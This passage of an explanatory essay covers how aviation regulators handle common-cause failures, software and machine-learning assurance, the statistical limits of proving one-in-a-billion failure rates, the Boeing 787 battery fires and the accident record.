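| 1 in 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the true probability is a thousand times the product of the two channels' probabilities. A third channel would not help if the same cause disabled it too, because the total would still be 10⁻⁷ even though the independent part would fall to 10⁻¹⁵. To justify the original answer, the manufacturer would have to know that well under one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, and it has probably not seen enough failures to measure that.

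The authorities don't rely on such measurements. Both the FAA and EASA count any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If the result would be catastrophic, the ban on single failures applies, and a low calculated probability does not normally rescue the design. Applicants look for shared causes in three ways:

- **Zonal safety analysis** examines what the manufacturer has installed close together. Engineers go through each zone of the airplane and check whether a harmless failure in one system could damage its neighbours, or whether a mechanic working on one could disturb another. They also consider decisions that installers make, such as how to route and support a bundle of wires.
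- **Particular risk analysis** starts from an event outside the systems concerned, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a bird strike, lightning or fragments from a broken engine. Engineers trace everything the event could damage at once or in sequence. On the DC-10, this means asking whether debris from the tail engine could reach all three hydraulic systems.
- **Common mode analysis** takes the events that the analyst has multiplied together and checks whether they really are independent. Two computers in different parts of the airplane may have the same mistake in their specification, come from the same faulty production batch, or undergo the same incorrect repair.

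These analyses depend on engineers thinking of the right questions. They rarely produce a probability, but they can change the fault tree. If two channels use the same cooling fan, the fan's failure appears in both branches and is a cut set by itself, like the shared brake valve. The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes loss of cooling, contamination by fluids, and sensors that feed several systems. It also includes safety devices, such as a cut-out that protects equipment from overheating but may disconnect more than one subsystem.

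Ageing can also make failures coincide. The formulas use a part's steady failure rate, after the period of early defects and before it starts to wear out. Two identical pumps that have carried the same load since the airplane was new may wear out at about the same time. The FAA therefore asks applicants to consider ageing when they schedule maintenance for similar backup parts, and to set replacement times where necessary.

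### How analysts treat uncertain failure rates

Component failure rates are imprecise, which is why the FAA accepts results "on the order of" a limit, and multiplying them together compounds the error. If every failure rate in the seven-cut-set example were twice as high as assumed, the cut sets with two events would become four times as probable and the one with three events eight times. The total would rise from 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic conditions, to 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds it by more than the factor of three that the FAA tolerates.

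Probabilities of outside events can be even less certain. Applicants may include conditions such as strong crosswinds in a fault tree, and the FAA publishes values that they can use without further justification. For a flight condition in which the pilots need a stall warning, it lists two values: 1 in 100 flights, based on observations in service, and 4 in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Using the lower value makes the calculated probability of any cut set that includes the event 2,500 times smaller.

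The FAA asks applicants to justify failure rates, exposure times, independence and assumptions about pilots. Applicants can support a failure rate with experience from similar equipment, but should allow for differences in design, use and environment. A pump that has lasted well on long flights may not last as well on an airplane that takes off and lands eight times a day.

An applicant that cannot validate a critical failure rate can use a pessimistic value, shorten the time between inspections, or show that the conclusion holds across the plausible range of values. The conclusion of the seven-cut-set example would not hold if its failure rates could be wrong by a factor of two.

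Extra caution can be relaxed later, because the FAA lets a manufacturer use data collected after the airplane enters service to extend the intervals between checks. But an engineer can add a margin only for a failure that is already in the fault tree. Airliners in service have sometimes had failures that their manufacturers had calculated to be extremely improbable.

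## What is required without a probability: single failures, human error, software and machine learning

Some causes of catastrophe have no usable failure rate. Regulators deal with them by banning certain designs, requiring particular features, or specifying how carefully a company must work. These requirements apply alongside the probability limits.

### Single failures

Suppose one rod connects the pilots' controls to the elevator, and the manufacturer calculates that it will break 10⁻¹² times per flight hour, a thousandth of the limit for a catastrophic condition. If losing the rod would crash the airplane, the design still violates section 25.1309, because the FAA tells applicants to assume that any single part will fail, whatever its probability. The manufacturer cannot argue that the break is unforeseeable because the calculated rate is so low. It has to give the pilots another way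 to control pitch.

The calculated figure covers only the causes of failure that the engineers considered. The FAA applies similar reasoning to structural parts inside systems, such as rods and brackets. Under a separate rule, section 25.571, manufacturers must show that structure can tolerate fatigue and damage. But a part that meets that rule may still fail for a reason the rule does not address, so the FAA does not accept compliance alone as grounds for assuming that the part will never fail. It makes an exception for the main structure of the landing gear and for the control surfaces themselves, which are impractical to duplicate.

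The ban also has two general exceptions. The FAA may accept a single failure if it would be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are extremely remote. It may also accept one if the failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. A low failure rate cannot replace that judgment about how a part could break.

For some equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA applies neither the ban nor the probability limits. People may have to evacuate an airplane in so many circumstances that the agency could not define scenarios for applicants to test their designs against. It therefore requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability, much as the early airworthiness codes did.

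### Errors by crews and mechanics

The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. A mechanic who installs a pump backwards has made an error, which may then cause a failure. The agency considers it infeasible at present to estimate the probability of maintenance or pilot errors. Nuclear engineers include estimates of operator error in their risk assessments, so not every safety regulator shares the FAA's position.

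Applicants still have to consider the errors that mechanics can reasonably be expected to make, and those that pilots may make after a failure. They address these errors through design, for example by shaping a connector so that it fits only one way, putting a guard over a switch, or moving two switches apart so that a busy pilot does not press the wrong one. Section 25.1309(c) requires systems and controls that minimise crew errors which could create further hazards.

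The FAA sometimes lets this unquantified risk outweigh a quantified one. More frequent inspections can often keep a latent failure within the 1/1000 limit, but mechanics who have to take apart a complicated unit beside the runway might reassemble it wrongly. The FAA then accepts a longer inspection interval so that a properly equipped workshop can do the job, because it judges that this makes the airplane safer even though the calculated probability is worse.

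### Sabotage

The FAA's analysis includes outside events such as lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Engineers can use data from past flights to estimate how often lightning strikes an airplane. But an attacker can choose the moment, learn from failed attempts and disable every backup on the same day, so neither a historical rate nor the assumption that backups fail independently is reliable.

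Separate standards from RTCA, an American standards organisation, cover electronic attacks, which ARP4761A leaves out. DO-326 describes the security process for certification, DO-356 the methods, and DO-355 how to keep airplanes secure in service. EASA added information security to its specifications for large airplanes and helicopters in 2020, according to its concept paper on machine learning. Applicants have to assess the risk from what the agency calls "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction".

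### Why design errors have no failure rate

Unlike pumps, which wear out at different times, software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first flight, and the same input in the same circumstances produces the same fault every time, in every copy. Suppose a navigation program cannot handle a longitude of 180 degrees. An airplane with three computers running that program loses all three when it crosses that meridian, so the backups don't help. An airline that flies only within Europe would never see the fault, but one that crosses the Pacific would see it every day, so a failure rate per hour would depend on the airline's routes as much as on the program.

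Engineers once found such mistakes by testing everything a system could do. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but complex ones have too many states to test. A unit with 64 on-off inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. In 1998, an advisory working group warned the FAA that techniques designed for simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones that rely on software.

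For those systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which has to give "an adequate level of confidence" that a company has found and corrected its mistakes. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous the work has to be.

### Development assurance levels

ARP4754B and ARP4761A grade this rigour from A to E. Engineers start with the functional hazard assessment and assign a function level A if an error in it could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. They then assign levels to the software and hardware items that perform the function. DO-178C contains the detailed objectives for software, and DO-254 contains those for electronic hardware.

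| Level | Worst effect of an error | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

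Some parts of a catastrophic function can be developed below level A. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independently developed parts, such as a main braking system and a backup based on a different design, the manufacturer can develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. But it has to show that the teams developing them are unlikely to make the same mistake. If both teams work from one faulty specification, the backup does not justify a lower level. The level depends on severity and independence, so a low hardware failure rate does not justify a lower one either.

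Even experienced companies need help with this process. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) explains parts of ARP4754B that users might find unclear.

### What level A demands of software

A level A team first writes software requirements and traces each one to a system requirement. It then refines them until a programmer can write code from them, and traces every piece of code back to a requirement. A reviewer who finds an instruction to close a valve should be able to find out why it is there. If the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, adds any that the team can't trace to the original code, the team has to verify those separately.

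The team writes its tests from the requirements, then measures how much of the code those tests exercise (structural coverage). If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

At level A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software raises the ground spoilers, panels that help the airplane stay on the runway, only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the thrust levers are at idle. Four well-chosen tests, out of eight possible combinations, are enough to show that each condition matters. At level B, the whole decision only has to come out true once and false once. Two tests could achieve that without revealing that a programmer had left out the thrust-lever condition.

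For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it. Programmers tend to test for the mistakes they already had in mind, and a second person may not share their assumptions.

### Does careful work show that software is safe enough?

None of this produces a failure rate. A team can meet all 71 objectives and still leave a fault in the program, and the number of objectives does not indicate how often that fault will cause a failure. DO-178C does not equate level A with one failure in a billion hours. If a manufacturer calculates a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the loss of all cockpit displays, that figure normally covers hardware failures but not mistakes in the displays' software, so the true probability could be much higher even if the calculation is correct.

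Defenders of DO-178C can reply that the standard is meant to find and remove mistakes, not to establish a failure rate. Its evidence includes tests of the finished program as well as records of how the team worked. Defenders can also point to the service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, reports that investigators have attributed no commercial airliner crash to a failure of software certified under the standard.

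That record is impressive, but it leaves out crashes in which software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement. In the two 737 MAX crashes, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so it did not fail in the standard's sense. Fail-safe design also deserves some of the credit, because backup systems and pilots can keep a software fault from causing a crash. *Bounding the Black Box* goes too far when it presents the 10⁻⁹ limit as something DO-178 demonstrates. The limit comes from the regulators' guidance.

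The service record therefore supports DO-178C as a good way to develop the kind of software airliners have used so far. It provides much less evidence about software developed in other ways.

### Components that learn from data

Suppose engineers want a computer to find the runway in a camera image. They could write rules for what a runway looks like, but machine learning usually works better. They collect thousands of images with the runway marked, and an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in a neural network, until the network's output matches the marks. The engineers can specify what the network should achieve, but they do not write a requirement for each weight, and they cannot tell what a weight is for by inspecting it.

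Two of the main checks in DO-178C then lose their value. Engineers cannot trace the network's behaviour line by line to requirements, and structural coverage becomes trivial to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also concludes that safety assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

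Machine learning developers also work differently. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts the fixed phases of DO-178C and ARP4754 with machine learning, in which developers repeatedly collect data and train models. A late change to the training data can alter the whole network, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually tell what else the change affects.

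EASA and SAE's committees call the substitute learning assurance. Engineers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on data it has not seen. They then check that the model performs as well on the airplane's computer as it did on the machines that trained it. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this process W-shaped because it adds a V for data and training to the usual V for design and verification.

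### Who sets the objectives for machine learning

The authorities still set the safety objectives. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A learned component that contributes to a major failure condition must therefore meet the same probability limit as any other component. The authorities are adding objectives for the evidence, such as how well the training data must represent real operations.

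EASA has started to put those objectives into formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA, the NPA responds to the section of the European Union's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the basic aviation regulation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment.

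The NPA does not by itself change how EASA certifies an airliner. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect the general AI requirements to the existing aviation rules. According to the terms of reference for the task, EASA expects to change all related certification specifications and their guidance. But the agency's September 2026 list of recent work includes only the first proposal. Until EASA completes the task, it can approve early applications through special conditions based on its concept papers.

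An EASA concept paper is non-binding guidance that sets out objectives and the means of compliance the agency expects to accept. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation with no human present, and took comments until 12 August. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also let applicants use large language models within strict limits on criticality, and let a component drop one assurance level if it clearly makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

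The FAA started with individual projects instead of general rules. In its 2024 AI roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing certification processes and depart from them only where they are clearly inadequate. The agency settles new questions case by case in an issue paper, which records how a particular applicant will show compliance. In a September 2024 briefing, the FAA (2024) also listed research into alternative ways to assure software. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency planned a policy statement asking applicants for early disclosure of any use of AI.

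One early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose it partly because mistakes would matter little. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The case supports that conclusion for low-risk advice, but it provides little evidence about a network that steers the airplane.

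### The committee that supplies the method

The shared method is supposed to come from another joint committee, SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114, which has worked on AI since 2019. Its members come from industry, universities and the authorities. They are writing ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. It should do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software, and the authorities could then recognise it in their guidance, as they did with DO-178C.

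The committee is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, reports that the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish the document in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The authorities and the committee all start with models that learn before certification and do not change in service. If a model kept learning in service, most of the evidence would be about a model that no longer existed. Any later improvement has to go through a controlled update. The table compares the other limits they set.

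| Document | Issued by | Kinds of learning covered | Highest assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Includes supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data | Limited at first |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA | Mainly supervised learning | C at first |
| AI roadmap | FAA | Models that stay fixed in service | Starts with low levels such as D |
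| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue (draft) | SAE and EUROCAE | Supervised learning only | C |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is the main technique that the first issue of ARP6983 leaves out. The committee intends to cover it in a second issue, and EUROCAE plans a June 2027 report on the gaps. EASA's proposed Issue 03 already addresses reinforcement learning.

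EASA gives two reasons for excluding learned components from levels A and B. The industry has little operating experience with the guidance, and nobody has yet worked out an acceptable means of compliance for some of the harder objectives. The manufacturer still has to do a functional hazard assessment, and it cannot use the draft ARP if the result is higher than level C. It could instead keep the learned component in a less critical role or use conventional software.

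According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different concern, that the draft of ARP6983 concentrates on the development process instead of the model that will fly. The usual criticism of DO-178C is similar, but here the regulator is making it. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of each model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. They would then have to show that the finished system meets those requirements.

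### From an error rate on data to the safety target

Like other software, a neural network with fixed weights makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as they do other software, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also base its safety on how often it errs. These views are compatible if the error rate describes how often the airplane will encounter an image that the network processes incorrectly. Engineers expect some errors to remain in a learned component, so they have to judge whether those errors are rare enough.

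EASA suggests a way to connect that rate to the safety assessment. Engineers choose a measure of error that reflects the hazard, such as placing the runway in the wrong position. They measure the error on the data they used for development, then add a margin for how much worse the network may perform on new data:

error in operation ≈ error on development data + generalisation gap

Engineers cannot measure the gap directly, so they estimate an upper limit from either the model's complexity or its results on separate data. They then convert the error into the probability that the whole component fails. If that probability is too high, they can restrict the training to shrink the gap or change the design of the system around the network.

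Suppose a runway detector misreads 1 in 10,000 images in the development data, and engineers double this rate to allow for the generalisation gap, giving an assumed error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image. At ten images per second, a one-minute approach has 600 images, and the detector would misread 0.12 of them on average. A conventional program can filter out isolated errors by warning the pilots to change course only if five successive images agree.

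Successive images look nearly the same, so whatever confuses the network in one will probably confuse it in the next. If the errors were independent, five in a row would almost never happen. If only one wrong image in a hundred begins a run of five, the pilots will receive false guidance about 1.2 × 10⁻³ times per approach. On a one-hour flight, that is 120 times the limit for a major condition. With the same filter, the network could misread only about 1 image in 600,000 to meet that limit, and 1 in 6 billion to meet the limit for a catastrophic condition.

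Averages can also hide the most dangerous cases. A detector that is right 99.98 percent of the time may misread nearly every image of one snow-covered airport. EASA therefore asks applicants to find conditions in which the error is unusually high and either restrict the component's use or add protection there. It also expects monitors that detect inputs outside the conditions the component was designed for. This is fairly easy for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, because engineers cannot define an acceptable image with a simple list of limits.

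The calculation depends on whether the test data represent real flights. Manufacturers can check this in service, and EASA wants them to record operational data, look for signs that conditions have changed, and update the original analysis. These checks could show that the estimated error rate was too low, but perhaps only after passengers have been exposed to the risk. EASA calls relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging" and says it needs more research.

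### Attempts to go beyond level C

Duplicating a network does not solve the problem, because two copies make the same mistakes. Even two different networks may fail together if they learned from the same images, and EASA asks applicants to check that the networks' errors are uncorrelated. A more promising design puts a conventional program around the network to reject any unsafe output. The manufacturer can develop that program to level A, but the program must recognise an unsafe output without relying on the network. It can easily check that a recommended altitude is within the airplane's limits, but to check that the network has found the right runway, it may need another way to find the runway.

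Mathematical proof can also show, for example, that small changes to an image will never move the detected runway by more than a certain distance. But proving that the network recognises every real runway would require precisely defining how runways look in all weather. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* found that proof, monitoring during flight and architectural limits each satisfy only some certification objectives, and no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

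Researchers are already studying level A cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries the Overarching Properties approach on an AI system that lines an airplane up with the runway. The applicant argues that it has defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way in all foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system can do unacceptable harm. These three properties replace a fixed list of activities, so the applicant doesn't have to trace every weight to a requirement. But the applicant still needs evidence for the second property, and for a neural network that evidence includes the same uncertain error rates. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), based on work from 2021 to 2024, also acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify such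 systems with confidence.

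## Whether the one-in-a-billion figure can be confirmed

The direct way to check a failure rate is to run the equipment and count the failures. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose a tester sees no failures and wants to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ. The test must then be so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it:

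e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. Airline service is also too short, since the illustrative fleet of 5,000 airliners flies only 3 × 10⁸ hours in its whole working life. If a failure condition never occurred in that time, the record would support, with 95 percent confidence, an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The manufacturer also needs its certificate before the fleet enters service.

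Engineers avoid the problem for hardware by combining the failure rates of individual parts. Software faults have no such rates, so a tester would have to run the whole program.

### Why testing cannot settle the question for software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the main ways of shortening the test. One is to remove each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. On the fitted trend, the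 program in the experiment would reach that level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the teams misread the same requirement, however, joint failures might happen once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing one, so they might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

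Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments like this can expose dependence when failures are fairly common, but showing that highly reliable versions are independent enough would again require an impractically long test.

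Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They explain that debugging has diminishing returns because the frequent faults are found first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Almost any test would miss a fault that rare, yet if its effect were catastrophic, its error rate would be about twenty times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

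### How far earlier evidence helps

Engineers rarely know nothing about a program before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results, and Littlewood and Strigini used it to ask how much the earlier belief can contribute. They began with an observer who has almost no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is:

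t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failing for another period as long as the one it has already completed. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even odds of running for a billion more.

An observer who already thinks a program is reliable needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting another million. To conclude this, the observer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours.

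A good record with the same development method could justify such a belief only up to a point. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has established that the old ones were that reliable.

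Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and kept their conclusion but changed the emphasis. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so the doubt had partly shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the answers was correct. They also argued that careful development supports the claim that a program has no dangerous faults better than it supports the claim that the program fails at a particular low rate.

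Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and know nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. After t hours of service without a failure, the chance that it fails in the next t hours is at most about 2.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for an observer with no prior opinion. A small early fleet can thus provide evidence for the larger fleet that follows. This is probably the best statistical case for certifying software by the quality of its development, but it needs a justified figure in place of the assumed 90 percent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry did not collect the necessary evidence, such as how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false.

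Doubt about the argument for a failure probability also limits what can be claimed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines the effect of this doubt. If an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, but can say nothing about the remaining 1 percent, the worst case is that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The expert can then guarantee an overall failure probability of only about one in a hundred. Under this worst-case assumption, the expert could guarantee a figure near one in a billion only if their doubt were also about one in a billion.

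*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, with the caveat that the technique can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s capped the reliability that plant designers could claim for software. They could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to provide separate protection. Airliner certification sets no such cap and relies on development assurance instead.

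### The Boeing 787 battery

Predictions about hardware can also be wrong, especially for new technology. The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model, a main battery and one for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed battery venting with smoke and fire as catastrophic, and venting without fire as hazardous. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours.

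On 7 January 2013, mechanics in Boston found smoke and two flames coming from the auxiliary battery of a parked Japan Airlines 787. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 vented in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The FAA grounded U.S. 787s the same day. Both battery failures happened before the world's 787 fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, even allowing for people's tendency to study the predictions that fail and ignore the many that do not. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours and called the original calculation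 "probably inappropriate".

The rate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had already sold. None had failed, so the company used statistical methods to estimate a low failure rate and applied it to the airplane. Applying it this way is justified only if the airplane's cells work under similar conditions. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two, although an airplane's battery undergoes altitude changes that an industrial one does not.

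Boeing had also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without fire or spreading to its neighbours. In Boston, all eight cells overheated. The assumption rested largely on a test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a preproduction battery. The test battery was not grounded as it would be on the airplane, and it was far below its maximum operating temperature of 158°F. After the incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The overheating spread in the two they had grounded and connected to the charger, but not in the third. In a test by American investigators, overheating also spread in an ungrounded battery at 158°F.

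Because of this assumption, Boeing's safety assessment treated overcharging as the only known cause of a battery fire. The company required overcharging to be extremely improbable and designed protection against it. But the fire in Boston started from an internal short circuit, which the fault tree did not connect to fire, so a more accurate failure rate for overcharging would not have helped.

Several reviews by FAA engineers and by Boeing employees acting for the agency missed the problem. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA, in recommendation A-14-119, to give its certification engineers written guidance and training on justifying assumptions about new technology. The FAA says that revision 1B of its circular contains this guidance. But Boeing had used the earlier "Arsenal" draft, which already gave much the same advice, and Boeing's analysis did not follow it. The new circular makes the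 advice official, but whether that changes much depends on whether reviewers will challenge assumptions.

Boeing's redesign relied less on prediction. It made short circuits less likely, insulated the cells from one another, and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries gas and heat out of the airplane. If the new failure-rate estimate is also wrong, the enclosure should still keep a battery failure from endangering the flight.

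### What the accident record confirms

The prediction about the 787 battery is only one of many. The accident record, which covers every system on every airliner, is very good. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. An average over several years is more informative, because the number of fatal accidents varies widely from year to year; IATA counted one in 2023 and seven in 2024. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, fatal accidents averaged one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

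The table converts these per-flight figures to hourly rates so that they can be compared with the 10⁻⁷ per hour that British officials allowed for all of an airplane's systems together. The conversion assumes an average flight of 2.5 hours, as in the FAA's worked example.

| Measure | Per flight | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, 2025 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fatal accidents, 2025 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
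| Fatal accidents, 2021–2025 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| British allowance for systems alone | | 10⁻⁷ |

Fatal accidents from all causes, including pilot error and weather, are now rarer than the allowance for systems alone, if the average flight lasts more than about 1.8 hours. If systems still cause a tenth of these accidents, as officials estimated in the 1960s, their rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fourteenth of the allowance. Regulators who repeated the British calculation with today's rate would get a limit of 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour for each catastrophic condition.

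The categories do not match exactly. A fatal accident may kill only one person, while the FAA's definition of a catastrophic condition requires two deaths. An accident that destroys an airplane may kill nobody. IATA includes turboprops, which had 15 of the 51 accidents in 2025. Boeing's figures cover only jets heavier than 60,000 pounds and leave out those built in the former Soviet Union, according to SKYbrary's *Boeing Annual Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*. They also exclude sabotage, hijacking and military action.

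The actual share of accidents due to systems is harder to establish than the total. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers 1959 to 2025, sorts accidents by an international list of categories. The list includes failures of engines and other components, but these categories don't match the failure conditions in section 25.1309. An engine burst is a component failure, for example, yet the FAA exempts it from the probability limit. A crash like either of the two 737 MAX crashes could appear under loss of control, although a system caused it.

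None of these differences is likely to overturn the main result, that the world fleet as a whole meets the allowance for systems. But the result is little evidence that a particular failure condition on a particular airplane meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. A new design with a serious weakness can have little effect on an average over thousands of mature airplanes. The two battery failures of January 2013 killed nobody, so a count of fatal accidents would not include them.

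### Two explanations for the record

The FAA cites the service record as its reason for keeping the 10⁻⁹ figure. On this view, the targets and methods work even if nobody can verify each calculation. Later events give this view some support. In 1993, Butler and Finelli warned that major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency" unless methods for life-critical software changed substantially. Airliners have since come to depend far more on software, but fatal accidents have become rarer.

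John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers establish that technologies are safe, attributes the safety of airliners mainly to slow design change and learning from accidents. Manufacturers keep most of a proven design when they develop a new airliner, and accident investigators find weaknesses that the analysts missed. If he is right, engineers know that a new airliner is safe mainly because it resembles older ones that have flown for many millions of hours, and the calculation may only record what they already know from that experience.

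Littlewood and Strigini described the same logic in 1993, writing that a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build up a convincing record, could in principle make an ordinary product very reliable. They also pointed out that strengthening one part of a structure may shift the load to another part that cannot bear it, and that a correction to a large program may do as much harm as good.

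The two best-known recent failures fit Downer's account well. The 787 used a type of battery with little history in airliners, and MCAS let an old sensor control the 737's tail in a new and dangerous way. In both cases the manufacturer applied the usual methods, at least in part, and the prediction failed where the design was new. Defenders of the methods can answer that neither manufacturer's analysis followed the guidance properly. They can also point to computerized flight controls, a large change that did not cause the disasters some critics expected.

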